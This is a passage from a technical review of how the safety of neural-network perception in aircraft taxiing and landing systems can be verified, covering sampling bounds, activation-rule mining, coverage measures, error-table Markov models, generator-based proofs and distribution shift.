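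In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues put the limit for approximate proof methods at about 10,000 hidden nodes and recommend sampling for larger networks. Tools have since proved some properties of far larger image classifiers, as VNN-COMP results show, but those proofs cover only small input regions and don't give probabilities.

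The number of random inputs matters as much as the number of nodes. The fog formula from the previous section has only one random input, so a verifier could split that input's range into short intervals and add up their probabilities. The verifier would still need usable bounds on a large network's output for every interval.

### The distribution is an assumption

An exact calculation gives the correct probability only for the chosen input distribution. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-node network are always equal, $y$ is always 0 and the failure probability is 0. If $x_2$ is always $1 - x_1$, the failure probability is 0.5. Each input is still uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the answer of 0.25 depends on the inputs being independent.

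For cameras, the effect can be much larger. In the example with 10,000 pixels, independent noise exceeded the margin of $4.3\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $10^{-4}$. If all pixels instead become brighter or darker together, by an amount uniformly distributed between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, that probability rises to 48%. Each pixel's change has the same range as before, but the changes no longer cancel.

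Sampling can also misrepresent the changes that occur in flight. Levy and Katz cite lens scratches as a cause of random input changes, but their experiments draw inputs uniformly from the whole region, which changes every pixel independently. A scratch affects a connected group of pixels and stays there for the whole flight. RoMA's definition allows other distributions, so a tester who can simulate scratches can use them directly. A white-box method needs a formula for the scratches that it can pass through the network.

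A small failure probability also does not protect against an attacker, who searches for the worst input instead of drawing one at random. Webb and colleagues point out that counterexamples can occupy a set with zero probability, in which case a stability proof fails even though the local failure probability is exactly zero.

### From one region to real flights

To get a failure probability in operation, one would divide all possible inputs into small regions and add them up:

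$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_j w_j\, p_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the probability of region $j$ under the operational distribution, and $p_j$ is the probability that the output there is wrong. A local method gives at most one $p_j$, and only if the network's answer at the centre of the region is correct, since a wrong answer can be just as stable.

In the RoMA experiment, a VGG16 network had an average local failure probability of about 1.6% over the ten classes. The VGG16 network in the DEM experiment misclassified about 16% of unaltered images. The two networks were trained separately, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it suggests that local failure probability can leave out ordinary errors that are about ten times as common as the errors from small changes.

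Most of the weights $w_j$ are unknown too, and a camera produces too many images for a tester to examine every region. The tester has to pick some regions at random, which brings back the problem of independent tests. Even a proof of zero failures around every one of Xwing's certification images would be evidence from only nine flights.

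## What do statistics of a network's internal activity show?

While a network processes an image, engineers can record the value of every node, called its activation. Activations from thousands of images can show which nodes are on when the network is wrong, which nodes the tests never switched on, and how far a new image's activations are from those of the training images. Recording them only requires running the network normally, so it is feasible for networks far too large for a proof. The conclusions are statistical and apply only to images like the recorded ones.

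### SYSAI's white-box mode

SYSAI, the NASA tool that maps safe and unsafe conditions, also has a white-box mode. According to *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann), the tool's interface can read data inside a component as well as its outputs. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) lists three uses for this mode: analysing calculations inside a network, comparing networks, and studying how they learn. In principle, SYSAI's surrogate model could map a node's activation over camera brightness and contrast, just as it maps the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Designers might then see a group of nodes switch off before the aircraft starts to drift.

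The published taxiing results don't use activity inside the networks. The camera-fault results of He and colleagues used only inputs and outputs, and He and Schumann compare two trained taxiing networks by plotting the estimated distance from the centreline against the true one. The first network has a small bias for negative distances, while the second does better there but makes substantial errors for larger positive distances. Both steer the aircraft satisfactorily in the closed loop, which He and Schumann attribute to the controller's robustness. The distance estimates are internal to the taxiing system but are outputs of the networks, so a tester could repeat the comparison without the weights.

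SYSAI can also analyse the training data. In one training set, the aircraft always taxied down the runway in the usual way, so no images showed it entering halfway along. Developers with access to the training data can find such a gap without knowing the network's activations, but a tester who receives only the finished network can't.

### Rules mined from activations

Prophecy, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, searches the activations for rules that predict the network's behaviour. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, write a rule as

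$$\sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

Here $F_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ for input $x$, $\sigma$ is a condition on some of those activations, and $P$ is a property of the output $F(x)$, such as being correct. The condition may require certain nodes to be on or off, or limit each node's value.

The two-node network from the earlier sections, which computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, illustrates how Prophecy finds rules. Outputs above 0.5 again count as wrong. Prophecy runs the network on many inputs, records both nodes' activations, and labels each run right or wrong. It then trains a decision tree, which splits the runs by one node's value at a time until each group contains only one label. With enough data, the tree finds three rules: the output is wrong if node 1 exceeds about 0.5, wrong if node 2 does, and right otherwise. Knowing only whether each node is on or off would not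 be enough to separate right from wrong outputs, because node 1 is on for half of all inputs and only a quarter of those give a wrong output.

A rule's support is the number of runs that satisfy it. With 1,000 random inputs, the three rules would have supports of about 125, 125 and 750. Prophecy keeps only groups in which every run has the same label, so every rule is 100% precise on the data used to build the tree. That does not show how precise it will be on new inputs, so the tool also tests each rule on held-out images. It reports the rule's precision, which is the share of matching images for which the prediction is true, and its recall, which is the share of all relevant images that the rule matches.

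Gopinath and colleagues give results for two image classifiers. One is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The other is CLIP, a large OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks.

| What the rule predicts | Support in training | Precision in training | Precision on held-out images | Recall on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct "2" | 917 | 100% | 94.7% | 18.4% |
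| A correct "5" | 4,332 | 100% | 100% | 78.2% |
| A wrong digit | 54 | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP is right | 277 | 100% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 21 | 100% | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The first row shows that a rule's support can be misleading. Treating the 917 training images as a test without failures would give a 95% upper bound of 0.33% on the rule's error rate. The error rate on held-out images was 5.3%, 16 times that bound. The binomial formula doesn't apply to the training images because the algorithm chose the rule for having no errors on them.

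Gopinath and colleagues write that the CLIP rules "show potential", but the rules did only about as well as guessing on held-out images. Judging from the percentages, the held-out set contained 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it misclassified. The rule for correct answers matched 103 images, of which CLIP had classified 69 (67%) correctly, the same share as in the whole set. The rule for wrong answers matched 11 images, of which CLIP had misclassified 4 (36%), compared with 33% of the whole set.

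The likely cause of the tree's low precision on held-out images is that it had 263,168 activations to choose from and only 348 training images. With ten images, five classified correctly and five not, a node that is on at random half the time has a one in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 263,168 such nodes, about 514 would do so by chance. For 348 images the tree has to combine several nodes, but there are about $3 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose three. CLIP's activations may still contain information about its errors, but 348 images are too few to identify the nodes that matter.

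### Proving a mined rule

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with Marabou, the tool that found the worst image changes for the small taxiing network. It collects the training images that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every node in the layer. Marabou then searches these ranges for an input that scores higher on an answer other than the rule's. If it finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the node ranges to the values of a single image and, if that attempt also fails, narrows the pixel ranges too. The last attempt always succeeds because only one image is left, so a "proved" rule means little unless one knows which attempt succeeded.

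Marabou proved the rule for "5" at the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule sets limits on a layer of ten nodes, apparently the scores of the ten digits. The score for 5 must be above 2,202 and the scores of eight other digits must be below 1,779, so Marabou only had to exclude a 9. The rule is almost a restatement of what it means for the network to answer "5", which probably also explains its perfect precision. The rule for "2" uses on/off states of an earlier layer and is more informative about how the network works, but it was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou excluded six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

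In both cases the proof shows which answer the network will give, but not that the answer is correct. For example, if a badly written 3 falls within the ranges, the network will provably classify it as a 5.

Rules about activations can still help where nobody can state a requirement in pixels, because they are short formulas that a solver can use. Agogino and colleagues hope that patterns shared by many images of the digit 9 capture features such as a curve or a loop. A proof would then cover all images with that pattern instead of a small neighbourhood of one image. Only testing can show how many real images have the pattern.

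For ACAS Xu, where engineers can state the requirements directly, Agogino and colleagues report that some proofs required less computation when they used mined rules. To prove that every encounter in a set $A$ leads to an acceptable advisory $B$, the solver proves separately that every encounter in $A$ satisfies a rule $\sigma$ in a middle layer and that $\sigma$ leads to $B$. Each proof involves only about half of the network, and the two can run in parallel. The rule needs no held-out test here, because the solver has to prove both steps.

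### Rules for the taxiing network

Agogino and colleagues describe two kinds of rule for a TaxiNet network. The first came from image sequences for which the network's outputs were acceptable, meaning an estimated distance from the centreline of at most 10 m and an estimated heading error of at most 90 degrees. Marabou proved some of these rules and found counterexamples to others, in which the aircraft could potentially leave the runway.

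This property limits the network's estimates, not their errors. If the aircraft is 12 m from the centreline and the network estimates 2 m, the property holds, but the controller steers far too gently. A network that always output "0 m, 0 degrees" would satisfy the property for every image.

The second kind of rule predicts features that people can recognise in an image. The researchers labelled images by whether they contained a centreline, a shadow or a dark skid mark, and mined rules that predict these labels from the activations. Among the images that matched a rule, the network's accuracy was high for those with a centreline and poor for those with shadows or skid marks. They also traced activations back to the pixels that affect them most. When the network correctly picked out the aircraft's nose and the centreline, it estimated the distance between them correctly.

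The shadow result agrees with Fremont and colleagues' experiment with the shadows switched off. The skid-mark result fits less well, since the same team found that a tyre mark had a negligible effect on their version of the system. The two studies may have used different networks and images. Another possible explanation is that something else about the touchdown area, where skid marks are most common, could be causing the errors, since a rule shows only that two things occur together. Adding or removing the mark in the simulator while keeping everything else the same would show whether the mark itself is the cause, and this doesn't require access to the activations. Such a rule may be most useful for suggesting which black-box experiment to run next.

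### Neuron coverage

For conventional flight software, DO-178C requires developers to show how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC). These measures are of little use for a neural network because processing a single image executes almost every line of the code that multiplies the matrices.

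Researchers have therefore proposed counting nodes instead of lines. Agogino and colleagues define several such measures:

- **Neuron coverage** counts a node as covered if its activation exceeds zero, or another threshold, in at least one test.
- **K-multisection coverage** divides each node's range in the training data into $K$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- **Boundary coverage** counts nodes whose activations go above or below their training range.
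- **Top-K coverage** counts nodes that are among the $K$ most active in their layer in at least one test.
- **MC/DC for networks** requires tests in which a change in one node, with the rest of its layer unchanged, changes a node in the next layer.

Neuron coverage, the basic measure, is very easy to satisfy. In the two-node network, the inputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) each switch on one node, so two tests give 100% coverage. The network outputs 0.2 for both, and the tests miss a failure that occurs for a quarter of all inputs. If each of the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network is on for half of all inputs, 20 random tests cover them all with at least 99.97% probability. But those tests produce at most 20 on-off patterns, out of up to $2^{300}$.

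K-multisection coverage would detect the failure in the two-node network. With ten sections per node, full coverage takes 18 tests, and ten of them have outputs above 0.5. The example is an easy case because a single node's value determines whether the output is wrong. In a large network, a failure may depend on an unusual combination of individually ordinary node values, and a test set could reach full coverage on any measure that treats nodes separately without including that combination.

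Agogino and colleagues, who have built a tool for measuring coverage, say it is unclear whether covering parts of a network adequately tests its functions, important input features or corner cases. The analogy with code is weak here because a node that no test has switched on serves no particular requirement. In code, a statement that no test has executed may contain an unnoticed mistake, and an engineer can read it and ask which requirement it serves.

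Any experiment on whether higher coverage helps find faults also has to control for the number of tests. A set of 10,000 images will usually cover more nodes and reveal more errors than a set of 100, even if coverage doesn't help find errors. The useful comparison is between sets of equal size, one chosen for high coverage and the other at random from the operational distribution. Whichever set reveals more errors, only the random set's failure count gives a confidence bound.

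New tests also need correct answers, and Agogino and colleagues point out that labelling by hand is very costly. The alternative is to change an image in a way that should not affect the answer, but this limits which functions a tester can check. Taxiing simulations avoid the problem because X-Plane supplies the aircraft's true position.

### How far an input is from the familiar

In boundary coverage, a node whose value falls outside its training range counts as a success, because the test has reached new behaviour. During operation, the same observation could be a warning that the image is unlike anything in the training data.

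A simple count of such nodes is a poor alarm for a large network. Suppose engineers record the highest activation of each of 100,000 nodes over 23,442 images, the size of Xwing's real training set. A new image from the same source has about a 1 in 23,443 chance of exceeding a given node's maximum, so an ordinary image will put about four nodes above their recorded range on average.

A better measure takes into account how the activations vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

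$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $h$ lists the activations for input $x$, $\mu$ contains their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each varies and how they are correlated. Suppose two nodes each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with activations 2 and 2 is at a distance of 2.1. One with 2 and −2 is at a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. Other methods use the distance to the nearest training images, which doesn't require estimating $\Sigma$. Surprise adequacy, which Agogino and colleagues mention as an alternative to neuron coverage, scores a test by how different its activations are from those in training.

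The alarm also needs a threshold, which conformal inference provides in the same way as for surrogate models. With 999 familiar images that were not used in training, engineers can set the threshold at the tenth-largest distance. Another familiar image then has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This calculation does not show how many unfamiliar images the alarm will catch. To estimate how often it catches snow on the runway, for example, engineers need to test it on images of snow.

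Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar activations can miss an unfamiliar input. The two-node network learned from inputs between 0 and 1. The input (5, 5) is far outside that range, but it leaves both nodes off, as (0.3, 0.3) does, so no statistic of these activations can distinguish the two inputs. A black-box check of the input range would catch (5, 5). A familiar input can also produce a wrong answer, as a quarter of the inputs between 0 and 1 do in this example.

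Experiments with photographs also gave mixed results. LID, a detector that uses distances between activations, caught fewer adversarial images than the black-box monitor DEM but usually accepted more correct ones. Access to the activations did not by itself make the detector better. However, adversarial images are made to deceive, so an activation-based detector may well do better in fog or at an unknown airport.

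### Whether certification needs the internals

Durand and colleagues at Xwing write, "We choose not to open the AI black box." They say that examining the inner layers may help developers find bugs or investigate an accident, but certification evaluates the performance of the whole system and doesn't need it. They compare this with hardware qualification, where engineers test the finished part. They also argue that allowing only interpretable networks would rule out the better-performing ones and lose the safety improvements those could bring. Gariel and colleagues write that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, but are "not directly mathematically understandable".

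Agogino and colleagues say that statistical validation by black-box testing is often the most practical method for networks of realistic size. But they worry that testing may not be enough to show that faulty behaviour is absent, and that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs. They use activations to explain failures, to state properties that can't be expressed in terms of pixels, and to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The two groups agree that studying internal activity is useful in development, but they disagree about whether the results belong in the evidence for certification.

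Xwing's position is hard to fault as far as the failure probability is concerned. A guard that reads activations is still part of the aircraft's system, so a tester can measure the guarded system from outside like any other. The tester will see fewer failures if the guard helps, and lower availability if it rejects too many images. A plausible explanation of how the guard works should not reduce the number of tests required.

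The argument is weaker on the choice of test conditions, because the comparison with hardware obscures how much a measured failure probability depends on the operational distribution. Engineers can test a bracket at the extremes because one that survives strong vibration will usually survive weaker vibration, but a network may handle both dark and bright images and still fail when a shadow crosses the centreline. If an assessor finds from the activations that a detector's accuracy depends on shadows, and the certification flights all took place in the morning, the assessor has a reason to ask for afternoon flights. A black-box test can find the same weakness, but only if someone thinks to vary the time of day.

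An assessor can therefore use activations to decide which tests to ask for, and a proved rule can exclude particular outputs for a defined set of inputs. A claim about how often the network is right when a rule holds needs its own held-out test, which must be as large as any other. To show an error rate below $10^{-4}$, the network must answer correctly on all of 29,960 independent images that satisfy the rule. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues put on the taxiing network accepted 82% of the images, so a tester would have to collect about 36,500 to get that many. For a rule that matches one image in ten, the tester would have to collect about 300,000.

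Retraining makes this evidence laborious to maintain because it changes the weights, and a node that responded to the centreline may now respond to something else or to nothing recognisable. Engineers then have to mine the rules again, reset the thresholds and repeat the held-out tests. The same black-box test suite can run on the new network without changes.

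## How do perception errors become failures of the aircraft?

Aviation requirements limit failures of the aircraft, such as leaving the taxiway, but most tests of a network count wrong outputs. Agogino and colleagues therefore treat a network's own properties and its contribution to aircraft-level failures as separate things to assure. The controller corrects some errors when it receives the next image, while others build up, so one network can be much safer than another with the same error rate.

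The Cessna's control law, $\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$, shows both effects. Suppose the camera takes one picture a second and the position estimate is always wrong by 1 m. If the error alternates between left and right, the steering commands nearly cancel and the aircraft weaves by about 2 cm. If the error is always to the right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 1 m left of the centreline. The average size of the position error is 1 m in both cases. A constant heading error of 5 degrees shifts the aircraft further, by $5 \times 0.44/0.74$, or about 3 m, which is twice what Boeing allowed.

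### Five missed frames in a row

Suppose an approach fails when the runway detector misses the runway in five consecutive frames, and the detector misses 1% of all frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that five given frames are all misses is

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, because the same haze or low sun is still there. The overall miss rate is still 1%, but the probability becomes

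$$0.01 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0066$$

This is 66 million times higher. Xwing's certification set has about 388 images per flight. Over an approach of 388 frames, the chance of at least one run of five misses rises from 4 in 100 million to about 23%.

A test on single images in random order can't distinguish the two detectors. The tester has to keep the frames in sequence and measure how long the misses last, which takes much more data than measuring how common they are. With a 1% miss rate, a set of 3,488 images contains about 35 misses. If these come in groups of ten on average, there are only three or four groups from which to estimate the 0.9 probability that a miss is followed by another.

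### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their model of the taxiing system, with its table of error rates in place of the camera and the network, in four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's position into five classes (centre, near left, far left, near right, far right) and its heading into three (straight, left, right).
2. Run the network on labelled images and count how often it reports each class for each true class. This table of counts is a confusion matrix.
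3. Divide each count by its row total to get the probability $\alpha(s, y)$ that the network reports $y$ when the true state is $s$.
4. Write the controller $g$ and the aircraft's motion $f$ as simple rules, and combine them with the error probabilities:

$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{y:\, f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s, y)$$

The sum includes every report that leads the controller to move the aircraft from $s$ to $s'$. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A model checker then calculates the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, because the model contains only the table.

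The table shows that the network reported the correct position class for 62% of the 11,108 images and the correct heading class for 70%. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight, the network classified 2,139 (30%) as pointing left. It placed 24% of the 629 far-right images and 38% of the 398 far-left images on the centreline. Mistakes matter most at these two positions, which also have the fewest images, compared with 4,084 for the centre.

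In the model, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight leaves the taxiway only after at least three bad decisions. To leave on the right, it first turns right, which has a probability of 26.6% and happens most often because the network misclassifies the heading as left. It then twice fails to turn back, with probabilities of 19.9% and 17.2%, so the whole route has a probability of 0.9%. The corresponding route on the left has a probability of only 0.006%, because the network rarely misclassifies a straight heading as right and classifies left headings accurately.

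Păsăreanu and colleagues present their results as graphs. Stepping their published model forward gives approximately these values, with and without the guard that uses activation rules to reject images:

| Steering decisions | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | Leaves the taxiway, guard | Turns beyond 35 degrees, no guard | Turns beyond 35 degrees, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
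| 9 | 7% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

These figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. The steps have no stated duration, so the results can't be converted into a rate per hour. The classes are also coarse. An aircraft that already points left and turns left again counts as having exceeded 35 degrees, even if it was only a few degrees off before the turn. The model also treats position errors and heading errors as independent, which Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

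The error probabilities are estimated from a finite number of images, so the team also used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability. FACT writes the failure probability as a formula in the unknown error probabilities, 17 of them for the unguarded system, and finds its lowest and highest values when each error probability stays within its own confidence interval. The formula grows so quickly with the number of steering decisions that FACT could handle only three within two hours, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. Even then, the team had to leave out every mistake that never occurred in the data. Where they could include those mistakes, the interval hardly changed.

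The guard's reported reliability, like the probability of five missed frames, depends on an assumption of independence. The system aborts only after ten rejected images in a row, and the guard rejects 17.9% of images. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small abort probability as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works. But if each rejection is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of ten in a row is about 7%.

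### Light that lasts for the whole run

The Markov chain draws a new error at every step, as if each picture came from a different day. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and built a separate error table for each group. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would deviate too far from the centreline over 40 steps, assuming the worst distribution of starting states in which it has at least a 90% chance of being on the centreline and pointing straight.

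| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to a single table for all images. Its 30.7% is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, but it is nearly right as an average over many runs. If Watson and colleagues used the same images as the 2023 study, the reported accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs are entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average is 33%.

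Persistence matters little for this average because errors are so common that the aircraft often fails either way. It matters more when errors are rare and a failure needs several in a row. Suppose half of all approaches take place entirely in bright light, where a detector misses no frames, and half entirely in dark light, where it misses 2%. The probability that it misses all of five given frames is then $0.5 \times 0.02^5 = 1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, which is 16 times the figure calculated from the overall miss rate of 1%, ignoring lighting.

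The network also makes a one-sided error on dark images, which the controller cannot average out. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network reported "centred, pointing left" for 621 dark images and the correct answer for only 499, so the controller keeps turning right in the dark. For bright images, the network made this error 44 times and was correct 964 times.

An operator may not know in what order light and shade will come. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that still holds after every kind of stretch, whether bright or dark. If the probability of an error is at most $\epsilon$ in each stretch that starts under this condition, then for $k$ stretches in any order it is at most

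$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$$

In the paper's worked example, $\epsilon$ is 0.15, so the limit for five stretches is 56%. The rule is valid for any order but becomes loose for long sequences, as Watson and colleagues note. It also requires knowing in advance which conditions need their own table. The probabilities in these tables are again simple estimates without confidence intervals.

### A guarantee that includes its own validity

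*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) combines the closed-loop calculation with a check of whether the calculation's error table still applies in a new environment.

They start by replacing each error probability with a confidence interval. If 20 of 200 estimates in one state are wrong, for example, the 95% interval for the error probability runs from 6% to 15%. A model checker then assumes the worst values within all the intervals, and the worst possible movement wherever the division into states leaves the next state open. This gives a lower limit $1-\beta$ on the probability of a safe run:

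$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\left[\Pr(\text{safe run}) \ge 1-\beta\right] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The outer probability is the confidence that the intervals contain the true error probabilities.

The researchers then collect data in the new environment. They start by assuming that all error probabilities are equally plausible, update that assumption with the new counts, and compute the probability $1-\gamma$ that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals. In the example, another 20 errors in 200 estimates give about 96%, while 40 errors give about 2.5%. The combined guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

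A low confidence $1-\gamma$ does not necessarily mean danger, because the network may be performing better than the interval allows. For example, if only 5 of the 200 new estimates are wrong, the confidence falls to about 1%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, neither of which involves an aircraft. In one, an agent must come within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. For one comparison, the model checker's lower limit on the success rate was 58%. In four sets of 1,000 runs under unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded, and $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates were off by 2.45 to 3 units, the success rate fell to between 3% and 51%, and $1-\gamma$ was zero.

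The check therefore separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases, because an estimate off by 2.45 units puts the target outside its own 2-unit radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether those environments counted as different.

The guarantee was also much weaker than one based on counting successful runs. The validation data consisted of complete runs, and 1,000 successes out of 1,000 support a success probability of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence. The lower limit of 58% is so low partly because of the tiles. In a separate test with the system, property and confidence level held fixed, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the limit from 3.6% to 99.98%. However, engineers can reuse an error table when they change the controller, whereas they would have to repeat the complete runs.

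In the second task, a standard simulation, a car must build up speed to climb a hill while a network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures. The method gave a success probability of at least 99.9% from two reported starting points. Both are close to the goal, and the car is already moving towards it at or near top speed, so it needs only a few steps. The model used 100 pictures in each of 1,008 tiles.

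The reported confidence is weaker than the theorem requires. The limit on failures applies only if the intervals are right in every tile, but Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the tiles, because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. A median of 0.78 doesn't show how low the confidence is in the worst tile. They call the lowest confidence of any tile a conservative alternative, but it is only an upper bound on the probability that all tiles conform. If 576 tiles each conformed independently with probability 0.78, the chance that all did would be about $10^{-62}$. A realistic estimate needs a model that shares information between neighbouring tiles, such as the Gaussian process they suggest.

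Conditions that persist across steps, such as darkness, also remain a problem because the model draws a new environment at every step from one distribution. If the data mix bright and dark images, more data will narrow the intervals around the average error rate until they exclude the error rate of a completely dark run.

### Adding an image generator to the network

A white-box alternative covers every sequence of errors, including lasting ones. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* trains a second network, a generator, to draw the picture that the camera would take from a given position and heading. During training, a third network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the third network classifies as real.

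The generator also takes two numbers between −1 and 1 for variation that the aircraft's state does not determine. They are meant to represent how far along the runway the aircraft is, and so how much of a centreline dash is visible. The generator and the taxiing network are then joined into a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Existing proof tools can handle this combined network, although the researchers first had to train a simpler generator to imitate the original.

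The proof divides all positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a tool computes bounds on the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the two extra numbers. These bounds determine all the cells the aircraft could enter next. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and comes close to the centre within a few seconds. The proof does not depend on how long a condition lasts, because the two numbers may take any values at any step.

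The computed sets are larger than the true ones. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) attributes this partly to treating state and steering separately. For example, if an aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error between 0 and 10 degrees and its estimates are perfect, the steering angle is between −4.4 and 0 degrees. After one second, the heading error is roughly the old one plus the steering angle. Adding the two ranges gives −4.4 to 10 degrees, but the true range is only 0 to 5.6 degrees because the largest error receives the strongest correction.

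Cai and colleagues keep this link by analysing the generator, the controller and the motion together. They also chain several time steps into one large network, so they don't have to round the result up to whole cells after every step. For the taxiing aircraft, the set of states the earlier method could not rule out in the long run was 175% larger than theirs. Their method could also analyse a car's emergency braking system with 24 times as many pixels, for which the earlier method couldn't prove any state safe.

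Both proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Its 10,000 training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generated images are unlikely to include a runway crossing like the one that misled the system in Fremont and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The 2021 study measures part of this gap by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. A small distance is reassuring but does not extend the proof to the real image. In the earlier stress test, changing pixels by at most 2.8% made this same controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Changing all 128 pixels by that much gives a distance of only about 0.32, while a completely black image and a completely white one are 11.3 apart. This failure is consistent with the proof because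 the generator may be unable to produce the changed images.

Santa Cruz and colleagues use a geometric camera model, so their result does not depend on what a generator has learned. It bounds the error of a single estimate, but not the path of the aircraft.

### Proving one part and testing another

Engineers can also divide a system and verify each part with a different method. At NASA, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet did this with a research controller whose neural networks keep learning in flight so that a damaged aircraft remains controllable (*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, 2010).

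Neither simulation nor model checking was enough for the whole system. In 487 simulations with varied settings, slightly over half ended with an output that was not a number. These failures were most common at high values of one roll setting, but they occurred in every range of values. A model checker ran out of memory during the first pass through the control loop. The failures disappeared from the simulations when the team removed the neural networks, which suggested where to look. The team recorded the inputs that made the roll network fail and gave the model checker only that network's code. The model checker traced the failure to a value that the program passed to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting the value eliminated the failures.

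Thompson and colleagues found a serious bug but did not prove the controller safe. Still, they set a precedent for camera systems by testing the part that was too large for exact analysis and applying exact analysis to the rest.

A stricter version would prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as every position estimate is within, say, 1 m of the truth, and then test how often a run contains a larger error. If one image in 10,000 has a larger error, the probability that a run of 300 images contains at least one is at most 3%, however the errors are correlated. If the large errors come in groups of ten, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

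Watson and colleagues object that an approach that assumes a limit on perception error can't quantify safety once the network exceeds that limit. A single large error would count as a failure even if the next image corrected it. The taxiing network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied has an average position error of 1.2 m, so it would exceed a 1 m limit on almost every run. An error table can still estimate how often those runs end with the aircraft off the taxiway.

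## What happens when real conditions differ from the tested ones?

Error tables, confidence bounds and surrogate models describe a network under the conditions in which the data were collected. In service, the aircraft may fly to new airports, in unfamiliar weather or with an ageing camera. Engineers call a difference between tested and real conditions a distribution shift, and even a small one can multiply the failure probability.

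### How much the assumed distribution matters

Suppose 1% of approaches happen in a condition the tests left out, such as wet snow on the runway, and the network fails on 5% of those approaches. They add $0.01 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-4}$ to the failure probability. That is five times Xwing's limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach, even if the network never fails in other conditions. The network could stay within the limit only if wet snow affected at most one approach in 500.

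The failure probability also depends on how often each condition occurs. The detector in the importance-sampling example failed only on glide slopes steeper than 5 degrees. Its failure probability was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ when the standard deviation was 0.5 degrees, but at 0.6 degrees it would be $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$, about 13 times as high. An operator who estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees from 50 recorded approaches gets a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.62 degrees. Over that interval, the failure probability ranges from about one in a million to more than 6 in 10,000, and this range still assumes that the angles are normally distributed.

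If only the frequencies change, the tester can reweight the old results. The failure probability can grow at most $r$-fold if no condition is more than $r$ times as common in operation as in the tests. This doesn't help with a condition that never occurred in the tests, because $r$ is then infinite. A more general bound covers new conditions as well:

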